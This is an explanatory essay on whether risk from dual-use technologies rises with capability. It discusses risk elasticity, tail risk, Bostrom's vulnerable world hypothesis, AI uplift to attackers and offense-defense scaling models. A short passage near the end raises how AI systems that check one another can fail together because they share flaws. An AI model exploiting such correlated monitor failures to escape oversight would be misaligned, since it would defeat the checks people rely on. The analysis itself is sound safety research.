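# Capability and Risk in Dual-Use Technologies: Whether They Rise Together and Whether Security Can Separate Them

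## What it means for risk to rise with capability, and for security to separate them

A dual-use technology has both beneficial and harmful uses. The Haber process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air, gave farmers cheap fertilizer and Germany raw material for explosives during the First World War. Nuclear reactors supply electricity, and parts of the same fuel cycle can supply material for bombs. Biotechnology, cryptography, software security research and artificial intelligence (AI) can also help or harm. Such technologies usually become more powerful and cheaper with time. It is an open question whether the danger must grow with them, or whether protective measures can hold it down while the benefits keep growing.

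Part of the disagreement over whether risk rises with capability is about what "risk" means. Two people can accept the same figures and still disagree about whether a technology has become more dangerous, because one counts deaths per user and the other counts total deaths.

### Dual use, capability and risk

According to *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026), the US Office of Technology Assessment coined the term "dual-use" in the 1990s for technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction but also had peaceful purposes. Export-control officials now use it for anything with both civilian and military uses. That definition is too narrow here because plenty of misuse is criminal rather than military, and too broad because military use need not be misuse. *Conceptualizing dual use* (Hähnel, 2024) presents the civil-military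 definition alongside three others: a loose newspaper usage, the legal wording of the European Union's export rules, and a definition in terms of good and bad purposes, which is the one that fits here.

Hähnel describes three views of what makes a technology dual-use. Determinists point to the properties of the object, contextualists to its social setting, and intentionalists only to the user's aims. On the intentionalist view, nearly everything is dual-use, including a kitchen knife. Hähnel prefers the contextualist view, with elements of the other two. This mixed view is convenient for security, because people can then reduce danger by changing the object, its setting or who has access to it.

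Capability is what a technology lets its users do. It grows when the technology becomes more powerful, cheaper, faster or usable by more people. Diffusion is the spread of a capability to more people as it gets cheaper or as others copy it. For example, soldiers in Ukraine turned commercial drones into weapons, and Righetti and Boulanin name falling prices as the main reason they could.

Risk is the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm, over a stated period and for a stated population. Some definitions in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, likewise combine likelihood with impact. The product has the advantage of being a single number. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, instead defined risk as a list of scenarios, each with its own probability and consequence. They objected that multiplying the two into one number equates a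 likely small harm with an unlikely huge one. For example, one certain death a year and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a million deaths both come to one expected death a year, but few people would treat them alike. The objection is sound, and a workable compromise is to report the single number alongside tail risk, the part of the total that comes from rare, very large disasters.

Kaplan and Garrick also separated a hazard, a source of danger, from the risk that remains after people guard against it. The ocean is a hazard that poses great risk to someone crossing it in a rowboat but little to someone on the liner Queen Elizabeth. They summed this up as risk = hazard / safeguards, and added that more safeguards can make risk as small as one likes but never zero. Two current terms follow the same division. Inherent risk is the risk a technology would pose with no protective measures; NIST's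 *Inherent Risk* entry, written for organizations, defines it as risk "in the absence of any direct or focused actions by management". Residual risk is the portion that remains once security measures are in place, according to NIST's *residual risk* entry. Accident records show only residual risk. Nobody has measured the consequences of running a national nuclear program without guards or inspections, so figures for inherent risk are always estimates.

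A security measure is anything people do to stop a capability from causing harm. Some measures limit access, such as export licenses, customer checks, or controls on a chokepoint, meaning a scarce material, service or skill that a harmful use needs. Others are safeguards built into the product. For robotics, Righetti and Boulanin mention reduced functions, geofencing, monitoring and tamper protection. Developers can also release a technology in stages and watch for misuse, leave sensitive details out of a publication, or forbid certain uses in the license. Engineers repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them, and potential victims build defenses such as vaccines or network filters. Some AI companies tie the strength of their safeguards to capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which stricter rules begin. The people responsible for a technology may also decide to withhold it,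 hand the problem to a government, or accept the risk.

### Three claims that sound alike

"More capability means more risk" can mean that inherent risk, the expected harm without protection, rises with capability. It can also mean that inherent risk rises in proportion to capability, so that doubling the capability doubles the risk. Or it can mean that residual risk, the expected harm that remains after any protective measures, also rises in proportion to capability.

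Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others. Inherent risk might rise steeply at first and then flatten. Residual risk can fall while inherent risk rises if protection improves fast enough, and it can rise faster than inherent risk if protection decays. The European Commission's text of *Recital 110*, in the preamble to the European Union's AI Act, states that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". That wording is careful, or perhaps just vague, since a rise of any size would satisfy it.

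Economists have written the distinction into an equation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model the probability per period of a catastrophe that ends human civilization or permanently ruins it. Their formula is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

where δ is that probability, δ̄ a constant, A the level of technology, and x a policy choice between 0 and 1. At x = 1 society consumes everything its technology allows and gives up nothing for safety; a lower x means a larger sacrifice. The exponent α is the percentage rise in risk for each one percent rise in technology while policy stays fixed, which makes it a measure of how inherent risk behaves. If society lowers x by s percent for each percent of technological growth, actual risk changes by about α − βs percent instead.

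Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is above zero and that β is larger than α. Inherent risk therefore rises with technology in their model, but not necessarily in proportion to it, because α need not equal one. Actual risk can still fall. When s equals one, the change in actual risk is α − β, which is negative, but all the gains from technology then go into safety and consumption does not grow. These conditions on α and β are assumptions, and the sizes of both for any real technology have to be determined from evidence.

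### Elasticity and decoupling

A single ratio makes the claims comparable. Risk elasticity is the percentage change in risk that goes with a one percent change in capability. For large changes the convenient form uses natural logarithms:

risk elasticity = change in ln(risk) / change in ln(capability)

An elasticity of 1 means risk grows in proportion to capability. Between 0 and 1, risk grows more slowly than capability, and below 0, risk falls as capability grows.

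As an invented example, suppose that a technology becomes four times as capable and its inherent risk rises in proportion, from 1,000 to 4,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that security measures at first prevent nine deaths in ten, which divides inherent risk by 10. How residual risk changes then depends on how much that divisor grows.

| | At the start | Protection doubles | Protection grows fivefold |
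|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Inherent risk (deaths a year) | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Divisor from security measures | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Residual risk (deaths a year) | 100 | 200 | 80 |
| Elasticity of residual risk | | 0.5 | −0.16 |

The elasticity of harm is ln(2) / ln(4) = 0.5 in the middle case and ln(0.8) / ln(4), or about −0.16, in the last. The elasticity of inherent risk is 1 in both. Harm therefore falls only if protection improves by a larger factor than inherent risk grows, which here means more than fourfold.

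Environmental economists have names for these outcomes. The OECD's *Indicators to Measure Decoupling of Environmental Pressure from Economic Growth* (2002) defines relative decoupling as pollution growing more slowly than the economy, and absolute decoupling as pollution staying stable or falling while the economy grows. Applied to risk, relative decoupling means that risk grows more slowly than capability, and absolute decoupling means that risk falls while capability grows, which is slightly stricter than the OECD's definition. The middle case in the table is relative decoupling, even though twice as many people die.

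*Towards a theory of decoupling* (Tapio, 2005) set numerical thresholds for decoupling in a study of European transport. Tapio divided one percentage change by the other and treated ratios from 0.8 to 1.2 as still coupled, to avoid reading too much into slight differences. He called ratios from 0 to 0.8 weak decoupling and ratios below 0 strong decoupling. The two cases above would have ratios of 0.33 and −0.07, which leaves their categories unchanged. But over a fourfold change, the percentage ratio depends on the direction of the change. If the middle case is reversed, so that capability falls 75 percent and deaths fall 50 percent, the ratio becomes 0.67. The logarithmic version gives 0.5 in either direction.

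The environmental record includes cases of absolute decoupling. Sulfur oxide emissions in OECD countries fell between 1980 and 1998 while their economies grew, partly because energy use grew more slowly than output and partly because policy forced the energy sector to emit less per unit of energy. Decoupling can also reverse. Tapio found that the elasticity of freight transport to economic output in fifteen EU countries rose from about 0.6 in the 1980s to between 1.2 and 1.4 in the 1990s. An elasticity can vary with the period chosen, and it does not show what caused a change, since risk may have moved for reasons unrelated to the technology.

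Risk differs from sulfur in one important way. Inspectors can measure emissions every year, whereas a probability of disaster leaves no yearly reading.

### How the choice of measure changes the answer

Slovic reports in *The Risk Game* that between 1950 and 1970 coal mines became much safer by deaths per ton of coal, but marginally more dangerous by deaths per employee. A government that needs a certain amount of coal will look at the first figure and a union leader at the second, and both are correct. Slovic concludes that whoever defines risk controls which solution looks rational. This is perhaps too gloomy, since an analyst can report both figures.

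The same thing happens with harm per user and total harm. If the fourfold growth in capability is a fourfold growth in users, and deaths rise from 100 to 200, then deaths per user halve. The elasticity is 0.5 for total harm and −0.5 for harm per user, so the manufacturer can report absolute decoupling even though total deaths have doubled. Total harm is usually the better measure of danger to society, while harm per user is the better measure for a person deciding whether to use the product.

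Capability can mean what a technology can do or how many people use it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, examines this distinction for AI models and defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. A political or cultural bias that matters little in one conversation may shift public opinion across millions, even if the model is far from the most advanced. Röttger and colleagues judge that such harms are almost certainly happening already, but are less severe than those the most powerful models could cause, for example by helping with biological or cyber attacks. They argue that reach alone does not plausibly cause a catastrophe.

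That seems right for biased answers given to ordinary users. It is less reassuring once a model is powerful enough to help an attacker, because wider access then brings more potential attackers. For the same technology, an elasticity calculated against the number of users can therefore differ widely from one calculated against power, so one cannot replace the other.

### Average harm and tail risk

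Average yearly harm is a good guide to some dangers but a poor one to others. Car accidents kill people in many small events, so next year's total will resemble this year's. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), which draws on 2,500 years of data, finds that pandemic death tolls are instead extremely "fat-tailed", meaning that a few enormous events account for much of the total. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) reaches a similar result for war deaths and estimates that their true average is considerably higher than the observed one.

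A short record without disasters is weak evidence about such dangers. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a rule for drug trials: if an event has not occurred in n observations, its probability could still be as high as 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. Fifty years without a catastrophe are therefore compatible with a yearly probability as high as about 6 percent. This calculation assumes that the risk was the same every year, but when capability is growing, the early years are evidence about a weaker technology.

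Having some disasters on record helps less than one might expect. Taleb (2020), in *What You See and What You Don't See*, calculates how much of the true average comes from events larger than any yet observed. He takes a distribution in which the chance of exceeding a size x falls in proportion to x^−α; this α, the tail exponent, is unrelated to the one in the growth model. For n observed events the hidden share is, on average,

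Γ(2 − 1/α) · n^(1/α − 1)

where Γ is the gamma function, a standard extension of the factorial. With a tail exponent of 1.25, events at least twice as large are about 2.4 times as rare, and after 100 events roughly 37 percent of the true average still lies beyond the largest one seen. After ten events it is more than half. With an exponent of 2, the share after 100 events drops to 9 percent, and for thin-tailed harms it is negligible. The chance that the next event sets a new record is 1/(n + 1) whatever the tail. Fat tails change how far the new record is likely to exceed the old one.

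The calculation assumes independent events, an unchanging distribution, and a known exponent, though the exponent is hard to estimate from few events. It is more useful for showing how large the gap in the evidence may be than for filling it. To address the same difficulty, Kaplan and Garrick suggested adding an "other" category to every list of scenarios and assigning it a probability, using as evidence the fact that nothing in it has happened yet.

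Tail risk can reverse the conclusion drawn from the favorable case in the table, where yearly deaths fall from 100 to 80 as capability grows fourfold. Suppose that over the same twenty years the yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people rises from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. Expected deaths then rise from 1,100 to 2,080 a year, and the elasticity is about 0.46 instead of −0.16. The chance that no such disaster occurs in those twenty years is at least 96 percent, so the statistics would almost certainly show only the improvement. Yearly figures can also understate the value of a safety measure, since one that halves the chance of the worst case may be the most valuable in place and still not affect them.

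## Why a more powerful technology is expected to be more dangerous

Danger is expected to grow with capability mainly because deliberate harm requires several conditions to hold at once, and a more powerful technology makes most of them easier to meet. Accidents are a separate reason, since they don't require bad intentions.

### The chain from capability to harm

Somebody must be able to cause the harm and willing to do it. That person needs access to the necessary materials, equipment or services. The attempt must then succeed, and the defenses at the target must fail. Multiplying these links gives a rough formula:

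expected harm = people able × share willing × share with access × chance of success × chance that defenses fail × damage per attack

Each share or chance counts only the cases that got through the earlier links, and the "people" may be groups or states.

Because the links multiply, closing any one of them completely prevents the harm, so guarding a single chokepoint can be enough. Changes in several links also compound. If a new version of a technology doubles the number of able people, the chance of success and the damage per attack, expected harm rises eightfold. The elasticities of the links add up to the elasticity of risk. Suppose that one percent more capability brings 1 percent more able people and a 0.5 percent higher chance of success, while better defenses fail 0.7 percent less often. The elasticity of risk is then 1 + 0.5 − 0.7 = 0.8.

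Growing capability most directly increases ability and access, because automation and lower prices let people do what once took a specialist with a laboratory. It often raises the chance of success and the damage too. It can strengthen or weaken defenses, since defenders also use the technology, and models of the offense-defense balance cover that question. Willingness has the least obvious connection to technology, although a weapon that favors whoever strikes first can make even cautious governments more willing. None of the shares and chances can exceed one, so a link that is already close to that limit can add little more.

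### Ability and willingness

Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder with a certain technology if they could. The table shows what happens as more people gain the ability to do so, ignoring the later links.

| People able | Expected attackers | Chance of at least one attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.9% |

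In this example, more people become able to attack, but nobody becomes more malicious. The expected number of attackers rises in proportion to the number of able people, an elasticity of 1. The chance of at least one attacker rises almost in proportion at first, then flattens as it nears certainty. The expected number (middle column) is the better guide to risk if each attack does limited damage, while the chance of at least one attacker (last column) is better if a single attack would ruin everything.

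The example assumes that people who can attack are as likely to want to as anyone else. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that with the worst weapons, the people able to use them have tended not to want to. Someone capable of releasing a plague, he writes, is probably a highly trained biologist with a stable character, good prospects and much to lose. He acknowledges exceptions. The biodefense researcher Bruce Ivins appears to have been behind the 2001 anthrax letters, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. But when Aum tried to produce biological weapons, it lacked the expertise.

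Amodei fears that AI will end this protection. A sufficiently capable model could guide an untrained person through a difficult process over weeks or months and help correct mistakes, much as technical support does. People who are now stopped only by a lack of skill or discipline would then have the ability. Amodei quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned some 25 years earlier that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would let small groups cause mass destruction without large facilities or rare materials.

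If Amodei is right, the table understates how steeply risk would rise. Suppose that only one in 100 million of today's 1,000 able specialists is willing to attack, while the 10 million people who later gain the ability are as willing as the general population, at one in a million. Expected attackers then rise from 0.00001 to 10. That is a millionfold increase from a ten-thousandfold increase in able people, so the elasticity is 1.5 instead of 1. Past safety would also be a poor guide to future risk, because it would reflect the specialists' unusual reluctance to attack as well as their small number.

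There is little evidence for a negative correlation between skill and willingness to attack. Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against it. Amodei replies that where attacks are hard, those who succeed must be skilled, even if skilled people are on the whole less willing. This answers the objection but does not show that the correlation exists. Records of attackers show how skilled attackers are, but measuring how willing skilled people are would also require counting everyone who could have attacked and did not, and Amodei offers no such count.

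Amodei takes more seriously the possibility that people who gain the ability will not use it. A biological attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and could require months of patience that most disturbed people lack. He also observes that methods of murder go in and out of fashion. Serial killing was common in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common afterwards, with no technological change to explain the shift. This suggests that the share of people willing to use any one method varies over time, so the "one in a million" in the table could be far too high or too low. Amodei still considers attackers' reluctance a weak protection, because motives can change and committed terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, do spend years preparing. He thinks an attack is unlikely immediately after the ability becomes widespread,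 but he sees a serious risk over several years and millions of people.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known general argument that technology may become too dangerous. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray balls are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

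Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means killing at least 15 percent of the world's population, cutting global economic output by more than half for over a decade, or something equally bad.

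The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present state of the world, and it has three features. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible. Countries have no dependable way to solve global problems when their vital security interests are at stake. And people and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly themselves. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, or over 8,000 people worldwide.

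Bostrom's types of vulnerability correspond to different links in the chain. In Type 1, ability spreads too far. His example is "easy nukes", a world where anyone can build a nuclear bomb from common materials. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of fissile material that is hard to produce, but the physicists who first considered a chain reaction in the 1930s could not have known this. How easy a technology must be to use before it threatens civilization depends on how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort produced a disease that killed billions, civilization would probably last only a few years.

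In Bostrom's Type 2a, powerful actors have an incentive to use a technology destructively. Many strategists believe that the Cold War became more stable once each superpower could retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because neither side could find all of the other's submarines. If submarines had been easy to track, the side that struck first might have escaped retaliation, so each side would have had a reason to strike first. In Type 2b, many people each gain from doing slight damage, and the total damage is devastating. Bostrom's example is a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the real one. In Type 0, a technology causes devastation by accident.

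Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

### Objections to the hypothesis

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that invention is not a blind draw, because technologies build on one another in steps that engineers can explain. Researchers could therefore map what is possible, find the dangerous regions and avoid them. Bostrom accepts part of this, suggesting that the balls might have textures that hint at their color, and he recommends slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. How good the map could be remains in dispute. Ćirković puts the burden of proof on those who call mapping impossible. But a map good enough to protect civilization would have to show nearly every black ball, and past forecasts of technology give little reason to expect that.

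Ćirković also objects that Bostrom treats the apocalyptic residual as a fixed group. He proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalize many of its members, so opposing those regimes and ideologies would shrink the group. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so it doesn't show how large the effect is.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on an online forum, offers a more optimistic objection. Some technologies are antidotes to others, as vaccines are to viruses, so slowing discovery lowers the chance of having an antidote in time. A critic in the essay's discussion replied that discovering an antidote does not ensure its deployment, since an attacker may need to use a dangerous technology only once, while defenders may have to maintain protection everywhere. The author answered that an invention counts as an antidote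 only if it is cheap enough to be effective, so a virus costing five dollars per infection might call for a vaccine costing one dollar per dose. This answer preserves the claim by making effectiveness part of the definition of "antidote", but it leaves open whether cheap enough antidotes will exist and whether people will have them before an attack.

The strongest disagreement is about the remedy. Bostrom concludes that a general ability to survive black balls would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance, and for some Type 1 cases he describes continuous surveillance of everyone. The essay argues that a state with such powers would itself be a grave danger and might not use them to prevent disasters. Bostrom's paper doesn't answer this objection because it deliberately leaves aside the drawbacks of surveillance. The objection matters for deciding what to do if the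 hypothesis is true, but it has almost no bearing on whether the hypothesis is true.

### A threshold or a steady rise

Bostrom's hypothesis could be true without risk rising in proportion to capability. It requires only that some technology eventually crosses a threshold, so it could hold even if every earlier invention made the world safer. Vulnerabilities can also close again, for example when a defense becomes affordable. The hypothesis does support concern about tail risk, which good safety statistics cannot rule out.

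One of Bostrom's own estimates suggests that risk is not proportional to the number of people willing to cause devastation. He judges that halving this group, the apocalyptic residual, might reduce Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker, hundreds, or many thousands. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely, halving the number of willing attackers rules out devastation across about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, since log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3. That is a tenth of the cases if the range covers three orders of magnitude and a twentieth if it covers six. The elasticity of risk with respect to the number of willing people is then only about 0.07 to 0.15.

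In the earlier table, by contrast, halving the willing share halves the expected number of attackers. That number starts at a tiny fraction of one, whereas Bostrom imagines a technology open to almost everybody, with thousands of people ready to misuse it. Risk is therefore close to proportional to the number of attackers while they are scarce and barely changes with it once they are plentiful, which is a reason to act early. Bostrom makes a similar point about screening laboratory staff, which could help a good deal in the first years of a dangerous biological technology, when only specialists can use it, and much less after it has spread.

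### When helpful and harmful uses share an ability

Another argument for rising danger is that a technology's good and bad uses often depend on the same ability, so improving one also improves the other. Examples include the nuclear fuel cycle and spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it.

The argument holds in such cases, but it shows only that the potential for harm grows, not by how much. The same advance may help repair crews more than saboteurs. An attacker with the right skills may still lack access or face a good defense. The overlap between helpful and harmful uses also varies between technologies.

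Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), measure this variation along two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical appearance, whether its military and civilian versions develop along different paths, where and how people deploy them, and how quickly one version can become the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends on its range of uses and its cost. The table gives some of their examples.

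| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range rockets since 1970, space technology before 1970 | Aircraft, naval vessels |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology, long-range rockets before 1970 | Cyber weapons, space technology since 1970, drones since 2006 |

Vaynman and Volpe wanted to explain arms control. When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, countries need closer inspection to catch cheating. When the technology is also widely used, inspectors may learn military and commercial secrets unrelated to the treaty. Nuclear technology is hard to distinguish in this way but has few uses, so governments could accept intrusive inspections. For technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used, Vaynman and Volpe found almost no agreements. The one exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no system for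 verifying compliance.

Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 weapons technologies, splitting some into periods for a total of 29 episodes. They rated military and civilian uses as easy to distinguish in 18 of these. So even among weapons, uses that rely on the same ability often look different. But the proportion would be lower for technology in general. Vaynman and Volpe left out components and supporting technologies, such as microprocessors and electricity, and they expect most of those to be widely used and to have military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart.

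As a technology improves, its civilian and military uses can become easier or harder to tell apart. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and nuclear missiles with the same boosters from the same sites, and a proposed freeze on missiles failed partly because the United States wanted inspections that the Soviets refused. More ambitious space missions then required larger, specialized rockets, while the military moved its missiles into underground silos. By the 1970s American analysts could tell space rockets from missiles, and the two countries agreed to limit missiles. In contrast, as satellites became more versatile, their civilian and military uses became harder to separate, and three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed.

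The framework concerns military uses and treaties, but one point also applies to other kinds of misuse. A measure can block harmful uses and spare helpful ones only if someone can tell them apart. Otherwise, limiting the danger also limits the benefits. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be highly integrated and its uses to be hard to tell apart. They suggest that governments regulate what people do with such technologies rather than who possesses them, but concede that this allows a response only after the damage is done.

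### More to do and less checking

Accidents can happen without an attacker. The expected harm from them is the number of tasks people give a technology, times the chance of an error in each, times the chance that nobody catches the error, times the damage it does. Better technology usually lowers the error rate, which is a reason to expect fewer accidents. But when a technology becomes more reliable, people also give it more to do and check it less.

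Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a year and gets one in 100 wrong, and human reviewers catch nine in ten of those errors, so one error a year gets through. An improved system gets only one in 1,000 wrong, so its owners give it 100,000 decisions a year and dismiss the reviewers. Now 100 errors a year get through. The system is ten times more reliable, but without reviewers each decision is as likely as before to end in an uncaught error, and there are 100 times as many decisions. If the owners had kept the old workload and the reviewers, one error would have got through every ten years. The extra risk comes from how the owners chose to use the improvement.

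Competition makes the careful choice harder. Before the first nuclear test, Manhattan Project scientists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it would not. Bostrom asks what they would have done if the calculations had left a 1 percent chance of ignition and settling the question would have taken ten more years. They might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first.

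Powerful technologies can also create conditions nobody has met before, where expert predictions are less reliable. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, and at most 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. The fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the mistake was in this calculation and not in the one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Manheim (2018), in *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World*, proposes a "Fragile World Hypothesis", in which a certain type of complexity is itself a source of risk. On that view, many interacting failures can cause disaster even without a black ball.

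Checks help least when they fail in the same cases as the system they check. Amodei raises this problem for plans to have AI systems restrain one another. Developers across the industry use similar training methods, and many systems may derive from a few underlying models, so a flaw in one could be present in the others. Two checkers that each miss one error in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their failures are independent, but still one in ten if they miss the same errors.

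## Models in which risk first rises and then falls as capability grows

In several formal models, danger grows with capability up to a peak and then declines. The decline comes in some models because defenders eventually cover every weak point, and in others because society grows rich enough to give up consumption for safety. Both explanations depend on conditions that may not hold for a given technology.

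### Measuring the balance between attack and defense

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. Earlier scholars often described the offense-defense balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses, the balance is 3 to 1, which implies that $6 million would overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe object that the ratio may change with the amounts invested. A wall along half a border protects little because an attacker can go around it. Doubling its length closes the gap, so the second half adds far more protection than the first. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

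To allow for such changes, Garfinkel and Dafoe use a contest success function, which gives the attacker's expected success for any pair of investments:

E[S] = F(A, D)

A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and S measures success, for example as territory captured. E[S] is the expected value of S. They derive two measures of the balance from this function:

- **Ratio-for-success** is D divided by the smallest A that achieves a chosen level of success. If $2 million is just enough against $6 million of defenses, the ratio is 3. A higher ratio means an easier attack.
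- **Success-from-a-ratio** is the attacker's expected success when the defender invests a fixed multiple of what the attacker does. With a multiple of 1, it shows how well an attacker does against an equally funded defender.

Garfinkel and Dafoe call scaling offensive if both measures rise as the two sides invest more, and defensive if they fall. They argue that in many conflicts scaling is offensive at low investment and defensive at high investment.

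### The search for software flaws

Their clearest example is a search for flaws in a defender's software. Attackers want flaws they can exploit, and defenders want to find the same flaws and repair them. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. The expected number of such unknown flaws is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

N is the total number of flaws, and A and D are the attacker's and the defender's efforts, measured so that one unit finds one flaw on average. The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which cannot exceed N. The rest of the formula is the share that the defender misses. The table applies the formula to software with 10 flaws when both sides make the same effort. The elasticity is the percentage change in unknown flaws per 1% increase in both sides' effort. The last column assumes that each side finds exactly one flaw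 per unit of effort.

| Effort by each side | Expected unknown flaws | Elasticity | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.75 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 1.6 | −3 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | −8 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | | 0% |

When an attacker and a defender both search for flaws at random and with little effort, they rarely find the same ones, so the defender hasn't fixed most of what the attacker finds. As both sides put in more effort, the defender finds most of the flaws and few gaps remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the first stage "gap exploitation" and the second "defensive saturation." The number of flaws known only to the attacker peaks when each side finds half of the total.

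Ratio-for-success, the defender's effort divided by the effort the attacker needs, also rises and then falls. To expect to find one unknown flaw, the attacker needs an effort of 1.25 when the defender's is 2 (a ratio of 1.6), 2 when it is 5 (2.5), and 5 when it is 8 (1.6). Once the defender's effort exceeds 9, no amount of attacker effort is enough.

Under the formula, raising the defender's effort from 5 to 8 against an attacker with an effort of 5 cuts the expected number of unknown flaws from 2.5 to 1.0. Each added unit of defense removes A/N flaws, so it helps more against a stronger attacker. But if the defender's effort stays at 2 while the attacker's rises from 2 to 10, the expected number of unknown flaws rises from 1.6 to 8. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises a similar concern about organizations with lagging security, since attackers who replace human labor with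 AI could launch far more attacks.

The decline is less reassuring if a single flaw is enough for a disaster, because the attacker's chance of having at least one barely changes until the defender has found nearly all of them.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The software model assumes a finite number of flaws, N. If N is very large compared with both sides' efforts, the defender misses almost everything the attacker finds, and E[S] is close to A. More effort on both sides then helps only the attacker. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to have found the flaws that defenders find, so searching for them does little good. The most thorough study that Garfinkel and Dafoe knew of supported his argument, though not conclusively. Their model supports Rescorla's conclusion at low effort and contradicts it only when defenders can find a large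 share of the flaws.

The model also assumes that developers add no new flaws during the search. Otherwise, saturation requires defenders to find flaws faster than developers create them. If new flaws keep arriving and both sides find them equally quickly, the attacker finds half of them first, however fast both sides search. Faster searching still helps the defender, because each flaw stays open for less time.

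Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favors the defender. If they put in equal effort and find flaws in exactly the same order, the attacker has no flaws that the defender has not also found. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that automated tools may find the same flaws more often than human searchers do, which could offset the attacker's early advantage. They also assume that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last until none are left. They report that even with diminishing returns or overlapping discoveries, risk still first rises and then falls.

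The formula treats a flaw as closed once the defender finds it, but users must still install the patch. For this reason, the online essay *Vulnerabilities and exploits* predicts a difficult transition in 2026 and 2027 before AI comes to favor defenders in the long run.

### Troops, missiles and drones

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same rise and fall in a model of ground invasion. In one version, a front has 10 points, neither side can usefully place more than one unit of force at a point, and attackers must outnumber defenders two to one at a point to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly, while the attacker concentrates on a few points. With 1 unit of force on each side, 0.8 units are expected to break through. With 3 units on each side, 1.2 units are expected to break through, and with 5 units, none are. Five units are enough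 to defend all 10 points because attackers need a two-to-one advantage.

In this model, risk first rises and then falls if four conditions hold. First, a defender who fully covers a weak point must be able to stop nearly any attack there. Second, the defender must be able to cover every weak point with enough investment. Third, at some lower level of investment, the attacker must be likely to cover at least one point much better than the defender does. Fourth, the attack as a whole must succeed at least partly if it succeeds at any point, and fail if it fails at every point.

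Missile defense probably fails the condition that defenders can cover every weak point. For a ship that defends itself with interceptor missiles, Garfinkel and Dafoe use the formula

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each attacking missile, each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, and every missile that gets through hits the ship. Then 4 percent of the missiles get through, which means 0.4 expected hits from 10 missiles and 4 from 100. Expected hits rise in proportion to the number of missiles and never start to fall. To make them fall, the ship would need a virtual wall of interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible, because so many interceptors would get in each other's way and destroy one another.

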